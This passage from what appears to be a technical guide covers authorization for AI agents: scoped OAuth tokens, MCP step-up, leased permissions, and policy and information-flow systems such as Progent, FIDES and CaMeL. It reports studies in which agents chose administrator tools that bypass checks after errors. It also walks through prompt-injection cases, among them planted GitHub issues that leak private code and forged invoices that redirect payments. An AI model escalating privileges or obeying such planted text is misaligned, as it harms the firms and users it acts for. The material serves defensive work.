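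There is less agreement on how to choose the permissions themselves. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with industry, opened a project on agent identity in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be predictable when a company deploys it, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The August post draws on them, and a second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with working examples. For now, the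 project covers agents inside an organisation but not outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would apply to the firm's purchasing agent but not to a supplier's sales agent that writes to that agent.

### Four limits on a token

Most online services delegate access through OAuth, a standard in which an authorization server issues an access token that a program presents to the service. The basic kind, a bearer token, works for anyone who presents it. Four additions to OAuth each limit what can go wrong in a different situation.

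**A short lifetime** makes a leaked access token useless to anyone who finds it after it expires. If the agent's mail token ends up in an error log and expires after ten minutes, someone who finds it a month later can't use it, though a thief watching the log live still can. For long tasks, the program may also hold a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without asking the user again. Anyone who steals an unprotected refresh token can do the same, so it should be stored where neither the model nor its tools can read it.

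**Audience restriction** stops a service from reusing a token elsewhere. A restricted token names the service it is for, and every other service should reject it. Without this restriction, a dishonest price-comparison service could take the token the agent sent it and try it at the firm's order system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to discover and call tools. Its *Authorization* specification of 28 July 2026 makes audience restriction mandatory for tool servers that follow it. The agent's program must name the server when it requests a token, and the server must check that the token was issued for it and must not pass other tokens along.

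**Proof of possession** stops someone who has copied only the token from using it. In the version called DPoP, the program creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the program sends a proof signed with the private key, which that person doesn't have. Someone who controls the computer may still be able to sign proofs, since the private key is on it.

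**Rich Authorization Requests** limit what a token's legitimate holder can do with it. An ordinary scope such as `payments:create` allows payments of any amount to any account. With this extension, the program requests a token for a specific action, such as one payment of at most 1,850 euros to the paper supplier's stored account. The bank can then reject a payment to a different account even though the token is genuine.

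Only the last of these helps much against the forged invoice email. An agent that follows planted instructions legitimately holds its token and key, and it calls the right service before the token expires. Short lifetimes, audience restriction and DPoP are still worth having because token theft is common, but they don't limit what such an agent can do with its own token.

Support for the finer controls is uneven. An OpenID Foundation (2026) group that studies threats to agent identity told NIST that people expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. Guidance on the basics is further along. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines for US government agencies and cloud providers on protecting tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) lists issuing, verifying and revoking tokens among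 the topics. If the firm's bank offers only a broad payment permission, a small program outside the agent can hold that credential and accept only narrow requests from the agent.

### One token, about 40 tools

A convenient token can give an agent far more access than its task needs. Parkinson and colleagues consider a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, the code-hosting service, through GitHub's own MCP server. If the user signs in with an older type of personal token that carries the `repo` scope, the assistant gains about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them in all of the user's repositories. Summarizing one repository's open issues takes only two of these tools, both read-only.

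The excess permissions are dangerous because strangers can post issues in a public repository. In one reported attack, an instruction planted in an issue led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token limited to reading that public repository would have prevented this, regardless of what the model did.

A GitHub App, a registered program with its own permissions, can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and operations. But the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. People get tired of adjusting permissions and grant everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Those workflows run fixed scripts, so their needs are much easier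 to predict than an agent's.

### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

Broad permissions would matter less if agents reliably picked the least powerful tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios, from databases to healthcare. Each scenario contained a request and six tools, three ordinary and three with broader powers, such as administrator access or the ability to skip an approval step. Any one of the six could complete the task, so an agent never needed the broader tools. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this.

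The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", but a second call would succeed. The broader tools worked immediately. An agent had five turns, and the researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a broader tool while an adequate ordinary one was still available.

Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models took administrator powers or bypassed a safeguard more often than they widened an action to extra users or systems.

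Errors were a large part of the problem. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returns an error with a request to retry, but the model calls an administrative tool that bypasses every check. A purchasing agent could likewise export the whole supplier list if it had a tool for that and its lookup of one supplier's record timed out.

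General safety training did not stop agents from choosing over-privileged tools. Yang and colleagues tried an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the same model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is not very surprising, because an agent that enrolls a student through an administrator's tool has not been given a harmful request to refuse.

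Telling models to prefer weaker tools and to retry before escalating reduced the rate, but the effect faded after ordinary tools had failed. Training worked better. The researchers first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalized them for escalating too soon. The rate fell to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B and 18.9% for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, with little loss on general tests.

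Some of that gain may be specific to the setup. In both training and testing, the first call returned an error and the second succeeded, so a model could learn that retrying always works. All three trained models were also small. The results for the better models are encouraging, but an agent that unnecessarily chooses a powerful tool in even 5% of cases should not have that tool by default.

### Telling the model or hiding the tool

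The firm could leave all the tools connected and list the allowed ones in the agent's instructions. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares this with an MCP proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that removes forbidden tools from the list before the model sees it. The proxy also checks permissions at each call, in case the model names a tool that was not on its list.

Uppala wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool outside its job. In one, a user tells an analytics agent, "I'm the CFO", and orders it to override the access controls and issue a $5,000 refund. Each model was shown 71 to 182 tools. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model selected a forbidden tool.

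| Model | No guidance | Explicit list of allowed tools | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't select a tool that the proxy has removed. In the middle column, a clear prohibition left very different amounts of risk depending on the model, so an operator who had tested only Llama would have had no warning about Qwen.

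These percentages probably exaggerate the danger. Uppala forced the models to call a tool in every task, so they could not refuse or ask a question. When no permitted tool was relevant, they had to call either a forbidden tool or an irrelevant one. In a further test with 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy, the models were free to call nothing, and Haiku called nothing 99% of the time with instructions alone. It also completed fewer than 20% of legitimate requests correctly in that test, so its caution may partly have been a general reluctance to use tools. The models are small or older, and a current frontier model would likely do better.

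The case for the proxy does not depend on the exact rates. It added about 1.5 milliseconds per request in a test on a single machine. It also saves space in the context, since Uppala estimates that an allowlist for 500 tools would take up about 25,000 tokens per request. Compared with instructions alone, the proxy raised Llama's success on legitimate requests from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, even though it never blocked a permitted call.

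This kind of proxy controls only which tools an agent can use. If `create_payment()` is permitted, the forged invoice can still lead the agent to pay the wrong account, so the firm also needs rules on tool arguments ("Checking every tool call against a policy"). The proxy also depends on a trustworthy tool registry and a secure key for signing the agent's identity.

### Requesting more permission during a task

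An agent that starts with few permissions needs a way to obtain more. For example, the purchasing agent may have permission only to read orders when it has to correct a delivery date. The Model Context Protocol specification calls its procedure for this step-up authorization. It is a form of scope step-up, in which the agent gets a token with more permissions and nobody necessarily has to re-authenticate.

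1. The agent's program calls the order server with a token that carries the scope `orders:read`.
2. The server responds with HTTP status 403, meaning "forbidden", and the error `insufficient_scope`. The response also lists the scopes the operation requires, in this case `orders:write`.
3. The program combines the scopes it has requested before with the ones in the response, and asks the authorization server for a token that covers `orders:read` and `orders:write`.
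4. The authorization server grants or refuses the request, and may ask the user first.
5. If it grants the request, the program repeats the original call with the new token. It should give up after a few failures.

The server should list everything the operation needs in one response, so that the user isn't asked for one missing permission after another. It should also state the required scopes when the agent first connects. If it doesn't, the program requests every scope on a published list of supported scopes. That list is supposed to contain only what basic use requires. If an operator puts every scope on it, each new agent gets full access from the start and step-up never occurs. Before connecting a server, the firm should therefore check this list and whether the server supports authorization at all, since authorization is optional in MCP.

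When an agent acting for a user needs more permissions, it goes back through the authorization server, where the user can consent. An agent acting on its own behalf may also request more permissions, but no user is involved, so the decision depends on the server's policy. If the policy is to grant every request from that agent, the procedure delays an attacker by only a fraction of a second. A separate standard, RFC 9470, lets a service require a fresh login (see "Asking a person to authenticate before a risky action").

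### How permissions pile up

Combining old scopes with new ones lets the agent keep the access it already had. If it received a token for `orders:write` alone, it could no longer read orders and would have to ask again. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the preservation of earlier scopes and guidance on refresh tokens among the clarifications in the July version, and connects both to agents that work for long periods across several systems.

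The side effect is that permissions only grow. At nine o'clock the purchasing agent can do little more than read orders. By ten it has corrected a date, replied to a supplier and paid an invoice, and its token for the firm's tool server covers all of these actions. A forged email that arrives then could trick the agent into making a payment, which it couldn't have done an hour earlier. Each extension may have been reasonable, but anyone who approved them was considering one action at a time and not the combination.

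The firm can counter this most simply by ending the session after each invoice, discarding the tokens and the context, and beginning the next session with the starting permissions. Programs can also keep the extra permission in a separate token and discard that token after one operation. The specification recommends the combined request but allows a program to handle the error in other appropriate ways. The authorization server can also grant fewer scopes than the program requests, or refuse a combination such as reading outside email and making payments.

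In each case, issuing a token with fewer permissions does not cancel the old one, which may work until it expires. The authorization server has to revoke the old token, or the firm has to keep token lifetimes so short that the remaining access hardly matters.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more systematic way to reduce permissions again after they have been extended. In elastic least privilege, an agent always has a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, the most it may obtain without a change of policy. Above both is a ceiling, a set of permission combinations that nobody may hold in one session. Their main example is the Agents Rule of Two, under which a session may not combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that sends data out or changes something.

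The agent receives extra permissions as leases that expire. With the suggested settings, a read lease lasts at most 60 minutes and a write lease at most 20, and the agent can return either early. Ending a lease does not reset the session's history. If the agent has read private data, the session still counts as containing private data after the lease ends, because the text may remain in the context.

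Each lease has a price, and a program outside the model calculates it. The price per minute of everything the agent holds above its baseline is

**s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)**

with one term for each lease, where

- w is the power of the permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering;
- h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made other requests recently, including refused ones;
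- s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. With one of the three Rule of Two properties present, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The ceiling forbids the third, so no price applies.

The agent's leases draw on a budget that refills slowly, and all of them end if it reaches zero. A request that exceeds the remaining budget goes to the owner, who may approve a top-up. This builds on earlier schemes for pricing risk ("Sorting actions into risk tiers"), but it deducts from the budget for as long as the agent holds a permission and shows the agent the deduction for each option before it chooses.

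In the worked example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its session already contains untrusted input, because it can read public issues. Permission to read the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, which uses 9 units, and then requests permission to write. The session now has two of the three properties, so s rises to 3, and the recent request raises h for the new lease to about 1.22. The rate becomes 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. The agent finishes six minutes later and returns both leases, having used about 93 units in total.

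If the agent had requested both permissions at the start and held them for the full 20 minutes, it would have used 12 units a minute, or 240 in total. Most of the 147 units it saved came from returning the leases early. Taking both permissions at the start but returning them after 12 minutes would have used 144 units, so waiting to request write access saved only about 51.

The second example is an attack. While summarising issues in another public repository, the agent encounters a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository per minute. Because the requests come in a burst, the price climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth. Its budget doesn't cover a ninth, and the owner receives a single request that grows to cover 22 private repositories, although the task was only to summarise issues. Soon afterwards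 the budget runs out and all the leases end. The agent tries twice to publish the code through a pull request, a proposed change to the public repository. The ceiling blocks both attempts, even after the agent has lost access to the private code, because the session has already contained private data.

Both examples are short simulations. Parkinson and colleagues chose the parameters to make the behaviour visible, and they warn against reading the examples as empirical results. No real model decided to read before writing. The proposal's central open question is whether agents would respond to such prices at all. An agent might ignore them or save units by doing the job badly.

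In the attack, the ceiling prevented publication and would have done so even with an unlimited budget. The budget limited the injected agent to eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each, which is ample time to read them. A budget caps how much extra permission an agent can hold over a period. With the example's full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 units a minute, an agent can hold at most 300 minutes of write access in an hour, added up across repositories, unless the owner approves more. This reduces exposure, but an agent needs only a few seconds of access to leak a file.

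Even the ceiling works only if every route to an action passes through the program that issues the leases. If a tool server has its own stored password, actions taken through it aren't counted. Somebody also has to label the tools correctly, since a tool marked as read-only can still send data out if it can fetch any web address. And an agent hijacked by prompt injection can use up the budget to stop legitimate work.

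A small firm can do without the prices. Expiring leases, a ceiling based on everything the session has read, and a short list of things the agent may request are all useful on their own. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the varying prices add no guarantee beyond these and a budget.

### The purchasing agent's starting grants

The purchasing agent has its own identity, which names the owner as the person responsible, and it has no access to the owner's passwords. It compares prices on the web in a separate session that has no access to mail, suppliers or payments. For invoices, the firm starts a new session for each email. A small program outside the model issues that session's permissions as temporary leases.

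| Permission | When the agent holds it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read supplier email | Throughout the session | The current email and its attachments; no deleting or forwarding |
| Read open orders | Throughout the session | No access to closed orders or other sheets |
| Read a supplier's record | Leased for 10 minutes | Only the supplier on the matching order |
| Correct an order | Leased for 10 minutes | Quantity and date on that order |
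| Send email | Leased for one message | That supplier's stored address |
| Request a payment | Leased for one use | That supplier's stored account, up to 2,000 euros without the owner |
| Change bank details, export the supplier list, alter permissions | Never | |

The issuing program grants ordinary leases automatically if it finds a matching open order, so the owner isn't interrupted. It issues a lease for a payment in the step-up tier only after the owner approves the payment.

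A strict ceiling based on the Rule of Two would block even a 60-euro payment, because the session has read untrusted email and a supplier's private record. Parkinson and colleagues suggest either requiring approval for each exception or using a trusted hand-off that passes cleaned input to a separate session. The hand-off suits routine invoices. The agent passes only an order number and an amount to an ordinary program, which receives none of the email's text. The program checks both against the order, looks up the stored account and submits the payment with the bank credential, which the agent never holds.

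Replies to suppliers are harder to clean because they are free text, but limiting each session to one supplier reduces what they can leak. A manipulated reply can go only to the stored address, and the only private record it could contain is that supplier's own. If an attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox, the agent could still reveal the supplier's agreed prices and order details.

With these grants, the forged email from the supposed paper supplier can do little harm, because the agent can't read the other 39 records or overwrite the account number. If the false invoice matches an open order, the firm may pay the real supplier 1,850 euros too early, but it can resolve that by phone.

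After the first month, the owner should compare the permissions the agent used with those it could have had, and remove any it never needed. Making a leased permission permanent requires more care. Parkinson and colleagues recommend treating frequent use as a reason to review a permission, because frequent use does not show that the agent can safely hold it all the time. The permission to correct dates on open orders could reasonably become permanent. The permission to request payments should remain leased even if the agent uses it in nearly every session, because an automatic lease takes none of the owner's time and the agent has no use for the permission between invoices.

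## Checking every tool call against a policy

Permission to request payments does not specify which payments the agent may request. The firm therefore needs a policy, which is a set of rules about the arguments of each call, such as the amount and the account number. Its enforcement point must check every call against that policy.

### Rules the owner can read

An agent affects the outside world only through its tools, so a check on tool calls can cover everything it does. Tool calls are also easier to check than the model's reasoning because they are structured, while the reasoning is free text, as Shi, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Progent*, which presents a system for enforcing such policies. A program can easily tell whether an amount exceeds 2,000, but it can't reliably tell whether a paragraph of reasoning serves the owner or an attacker.

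The policy below, written in a simplified form of Progent's notation, covers one invoice session of the purchasing agent. When the session begins, a trusted program replaces the words in capitals with values from the firm's records.

```
forbid  create_payment  when amount > 20000
allow   read_email      when id == EMAIL
allow   read_order      when order in OPEN_ORDERS
allow   read_supplier   when supplier == SUPPLIER
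allow   update_order    when order == ORDER and field in ["quantity", "date"]
allow   send_email      when to == STORED_ADDRESS and attachments.length == 0
allow   create_payment  when order == ORDER and account == STORED_ACCOUNT
                        and amount <= 2000
ask     send_email      when to == STORED_ADDRESS
ask     create_payment  when order == ORDER
```

The enforcement point checks `forbid` rules first, so the `forbid` rule still holds if somebody later adds a careless `allow` rule for payments. It then checks `allow` rules, followed by `ask` rules, which send the call to the owner. It blocks any call that matches no rule. Progent has no `ask` rule, but it can get the same effect by blocking a call and referring it to the user. It can also stop the agent, or return a message that explains the refusal so the agent can continue the rest of its task.

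If the forged email from the supposed paper supplier fools the agent, these rules block every harmful call except the one that pays the new account, which the owner must approve. A firm that lets a separate program look up the account can leave `account` out of the call, but many payment tools require it.

Each rule checks one call at a time, so this policy would allow the agent to pay the same invoice twice. *Sapien* (2026) addresses this with a policy language that can refer to earlier calls, so a rule could limit each order to one payment. A simpler option for a small firm is to have the payment program refuse any order it has already marked as paid.

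### Policies that change during a task

The purchasing agent does one job, so a person can write its rules in advance. A general assistant might summarize emails in one task and book a flight in the next, so nobody can write a policy for every request. Progent uses a language model to draft the policy and a conventional program to control changes to it.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

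1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a model drafts a policy from the user's request and the list of tools. The policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read email, look up the Slack account and send a Slack message. These add permissions, so they need approval.
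3. The lookup returns the account name `alice`. The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that recipient, and the program applies the change immediately because it only removes permissions.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the instruction fools the model that maintains the policy, the model proposes allowing `send_email`. This is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.
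5. The agent tries to send the inbox anyway. The program blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, classifies each update. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

and an expansion otherwise. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If an update lowers a payment limit from 2,000 to 1,850 euros, no such arguments exist. If it raises the limit to 2,500, a payment of 2,200 is an example, so the update is an expansion. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one also counts as an expansion.

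### What monotonic confinement guarantees

Policy updates that narrow the set of allowed calls apply automatically, but those that expand it wait for approval. The set therefore can't grow between approvals, even if an attacker completely controls the model that proposes the updates. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

Monotonic confinement restricts only how the policy changes, so an initial policy that allows payments to any account can keep allowing them throughout the task. Protection also requires that the user's request is honest, that the model turns it into a suitably narrow first policy, and that every call passes through the check. When Progent runs as a proxy between an agent and its tools, it can't check calls to tools built into the agent. The approver must also recognize a harmful expansion of the policy, which may be difficult when it arrives alongside legitimate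 ones.

### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, another benchmark that plants attacks in agent tasks. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, where attacks had succeeded 70.3% of the time, the rate fell to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both benchmarks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero.

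These headline results come from a setting that approves every expansion automatically. Monotonic confinement therefore contributed nothing to them, since it restricts only unapproved changes. They show that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible policies, even after reading planted text. The researchers compared four approval settings on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Treatment of updates | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
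| No updates | The first policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Automatic denial | Narrowings apply; expansions do not | Slightly below automatic approval |
| Automatic approval | All updates apply | 1.0% |
| Manual approval | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Automatic approval did better than a fixed policy on both security and utility, because updates can tighten a policy as well as loosen it. The 0% under manual approval is partly due to how the researchers defined the reviewer. That reviewer never granted unrestricted use of a money-transfer tool and always rejected a malicious address, but a hurried business owner might not do as well.

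Only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from a share of updates how many approval requests a person would receive in a day.

Progent also helped models that were already harder to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attack success fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Attacks aimed at the policy model, including text telling it to allow all tools, raised the success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. Those tests covered three kinds of attack, and other defences have a poor record against determined attackers, which is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

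### When the attacker supplies an argument

A tool call can satisfy every rule and still carry out a fraud. Suppose the owner asks an agent protected by Progent to pay the paper supplier's latest invoice. The model hasn't read the invoice yet, so its first policy allows payments of up to 2,000 euros to any account. The agent then opens the invoice, which an attacker has forged, and the model restricts payments to the account number printed on it. This change only narrows the policy, so the program applies it without asking anyone. The policy now allows payments to the attacker and blocks payments to the real supplier.

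Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. The purchasing agent's policy avoids this problem for the account number because `STORED_ACCOUNT` comes from the firm's records. But some arguments have to come from outside the firm. If an email changes an order from 10 boxes to 100, the `update_order` rule allows the new quantity whether the supplier or a fraudster wrote the email. The body of a reply to a supplier is even harder to check, because no simple condition separates a helpful answer from one that reveals a price.

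### Following where each value came from

Information-flow tracking attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as the agent works. A rule can then depend on where an argument came from as well as on its value. FIDES, the system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft, uses labels of two kinds:

- An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both is untrusted.
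- A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If the owner and supplier A may read one document, and the owner and supplier B may read another, only the owner may read a text that combines them.

Two basic rules use these labels. An agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data, and it may send data only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

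If the integrity rule were applied directly, the purchasing agent could no longer pay anyone once its context contained a supplier's email, because the email could influence every later decision. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text, or have a separate model without tools read it and store the answer in another variable.

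In the forged invoice example, the planner might request a payment to the account held in a variable such as `#email_0.account`. The variable is labeled untrusted, so a rule that requires a trusted account number blocks the payment. The number in the firm's supplier record is trusted, so it would pass. For a message, FIDES can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted content in the body.

Sometimes the planner needs to learn something from the text. FIDES can limit the separate model's answer to "yes" or "no", or to a choice from a short list, which leaves little room for planted instructions. This is reasonable for a question such as "Does this email contain an invoice?", but not for "Is this invoice genuine?", because a single false "yes" could lead to a payment.

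CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model writes the whole plan as code, using only the user's request, and another processes untrusted text without access to tools. Christodorescu and colleagues note that this allows the plan to be inspected with ordinary program analysis. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the main difference between the two systems is that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES agent may open a variable, which makes its context untrusted.

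Fixing an agent's plan in advance does not protect the values the plan uses. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, attacked CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to let in their daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and grant access, but text planted in the message replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's. A rule requiring a trusted ID would have blocked the attack, but also the owner's legitimate request, because the message was the only source of the ID. A new account number in a supplier's email presents the same problem, so somebody has to confirm it outside the email.

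Prompt Flow Integrity, a design by Kim, Choi and Lee, alerts the user at this point. A trusted agent receives placeholders such as `#DATA0` instead of untrusted text, and a second agent with few or no permissions reads the text. If the trusted agent passes a placeholder to a privileged tool, the alert shows the user the actual value, its source and the tool that would receive it. The owner would see the new account number and learn that it came from an email. Users can also choose to trust a source permanently. This is convenient for a web page that only staff can edit but dangerous for a supplier's mailbox, which an attacker may later take over.

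### The cost in unfinished tasks

FIDES stopped every attack in Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests when its policy checks were on. Without the checks, 21 injections succeeded, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. The labels and variables therefore help on their own, but the policy checks are needed to stop the rest.

The checks also stop legitimate work. The table gives the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

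| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The banking tasks are the closest to the purchasing agent's work, and FIDES completed little more than half of them. Many of them tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The checks block this by design, since a forged invoice would also rely on the agent following instructions in a file. Other tasks failed because the model used variables poorly, and a better model can reduce these failures. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

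Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, put the overall loss on AgentDojo from designs such as FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30%. They also argue that such comparisons are unfair, because the protected agent gets no human help while the unprotected agent is treated as if a person approved everything it did. Many real agents ask for approval before every consequential action. In the researchers' tests with the model o3-mini, an agent that always asked needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19 and had a similar completion rate.

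Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the planner the rules that apply so it can avoid breaking them. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always requested approval.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which the agent then treats as trusted. An email with ten tasks then needs one decision instead of ten. This is risky for invoices. An owner who endorses the forged email because it looks familiar also endorses the account number in it, so the payment rule no longer blocks the transfer. The firm would do better to approve individual values and actions.

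Kim, Choi and Lee evaluate Prompt Flow Integrity on a combined measure of completing tasks and resisting attacks. On AgentDojo, averaged over several models, an ordinary agent scored 27.84% and an agent using Prompt Flow Integrity scored 55.67%, with no successful attacks. This design cannot be ranked against FIDES because their evaluations used different measures and models.

These systems also depend on people assigning the right labels. If somebody marks an email folder as trusted, the system treats every forged message in it as trusted. Costa and colleagues add that FIDES controls direct copying of data but not everything an observer could infer from the agent's choices. For example, if the agent emails a supplier only when the firm's stock is low, the email reveals that stock is low, whatever its text.

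### Central labels and filtered responses

Labelling every value requires changes to the agent itself. Ji and colleagues' SEAgent labels whole tools instead. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which a central policy governs every program and no program can change it. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is private or may contain unfiltered outside text. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases, and checks paths in the graph against its rules.

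One rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered outside text to a tool that makes moderately or highly sensitive changes. Such rules can also track requests between agents, so they catch an untrusted agent that gets a trusted one to act for it. In Ji and colleagues' tests, SEAgent reduced attack success to 0%, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection.

For the purchasing agent, this rule would block even a 60-euro payment to an old supplier, as a strict Rule of Two would, so the firm would need an exception for payments to stored accounts. SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, which makes it easier to introduce but leaves open any dangerous path that nobody foresaw. A firm with one narrow agent should instead block calls that match no rule.

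Another approach controls what a tool returns as well as what the agent requests. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe a trusted tool boundary based on a product of their employer, the data company Redpanda. The owner of a data source limits what any agent may see or do there. An agent's builder can add restrictions but can't loosen the owner's. The boundary can remove records, fields or passages from a response before it reaches the model. The firm could use it to hide account numbers from the purchasing agent.

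The researchers ran 3,621 trials with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, on simulated versions of two business systems. They counted a failure when protected data reached the model or its answer, or when a forbidden change went through. Agents failed in 57.6% of trials with detailed instructions alone and in 0.2% with the boundary added. The instructions led agents to disclose less protected data in their answers but barely reduced how often they saw it.

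The share of tasks fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly by design, because some tasks requested forbidden actions. The share completed both usefully and safely rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. Nearly all the tasks were ones in which the policy should intervene, so the trials show little about how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work.

Removing a value does not always keep it secret. In four of the study's trials, agents worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, an agent searched on a hidden field and learned about its contents from the number of matches. Filtering also requires a description of what each tool returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular servers had one.

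### The designs compared

| Design | Who writes the policy | What it guarantees | Cost in utility | Fit with browser agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, with optional fixed rules from people | No new permissions without approval | Little in its own tests | Poor; it does not cover clicks on a screen |
| CaMeL | People write data rules; a model plans from the user's request | Untrusted text can't change the plan | Up to 30% for designs of this kind | Poor; it needs tools with clear meanings |
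| FIDES and Prudentia | People label data and set rules for tools | Untrusted data can't trigger restricted actions | High for banking tasks; lower with approvals | Good if the task does not depend on untrusted page content |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | Developers and users set trust levels | Untrusted data enters privileged calls only after an alert | Interruptions for the user | Limited; it needs clear tool arguments |
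| SEAgent | People write path rules; a model helps label tools | Blocks the paths its rules describe | Little in its own tests | Limited; one label must cover every click |
| Trusted tool boundary | The data owner, then the agent's builder | An agent's own rules can't exceed the owner's limit | Fulfilled tasks fell from 79.1% to 60.9% | Poor; it needs structured requests and responses |

The guarantees hold only if the labels and rules are right and no call bypasses the check.

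Most of these designs work poorly for browser agents because a click gives them little to check. Prudentia avoids this problem on sites where it can separate the site's own buttons from text that users have posted. Kolluri and colleagues tested it on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, where attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model. The attackers never diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. But the test didn't include tasks that require reading the page, such as comparing prices. The agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which it can do without reading what others have written.

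Christodorescu and colleagues describe an alternative called ceLLMate, which applies rules to the requests that the browser sends to a website. Whatever the agent clicks, a purchase becomes a request to the shop's server with a product and a price. The rules depend on information from the site's developers about what each request means. Until developers commonly provide this information, the purchasing firm should keep payments out of the browser and use a payment tool with explicit arguments.

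### Who should write the policy

All these systems can enforce a policy, but somebody has to decide what it should allow. No developer lists the permissions for each task a general agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the user's request is often vague, and that the information that would clarify it may come from untrusted sources.

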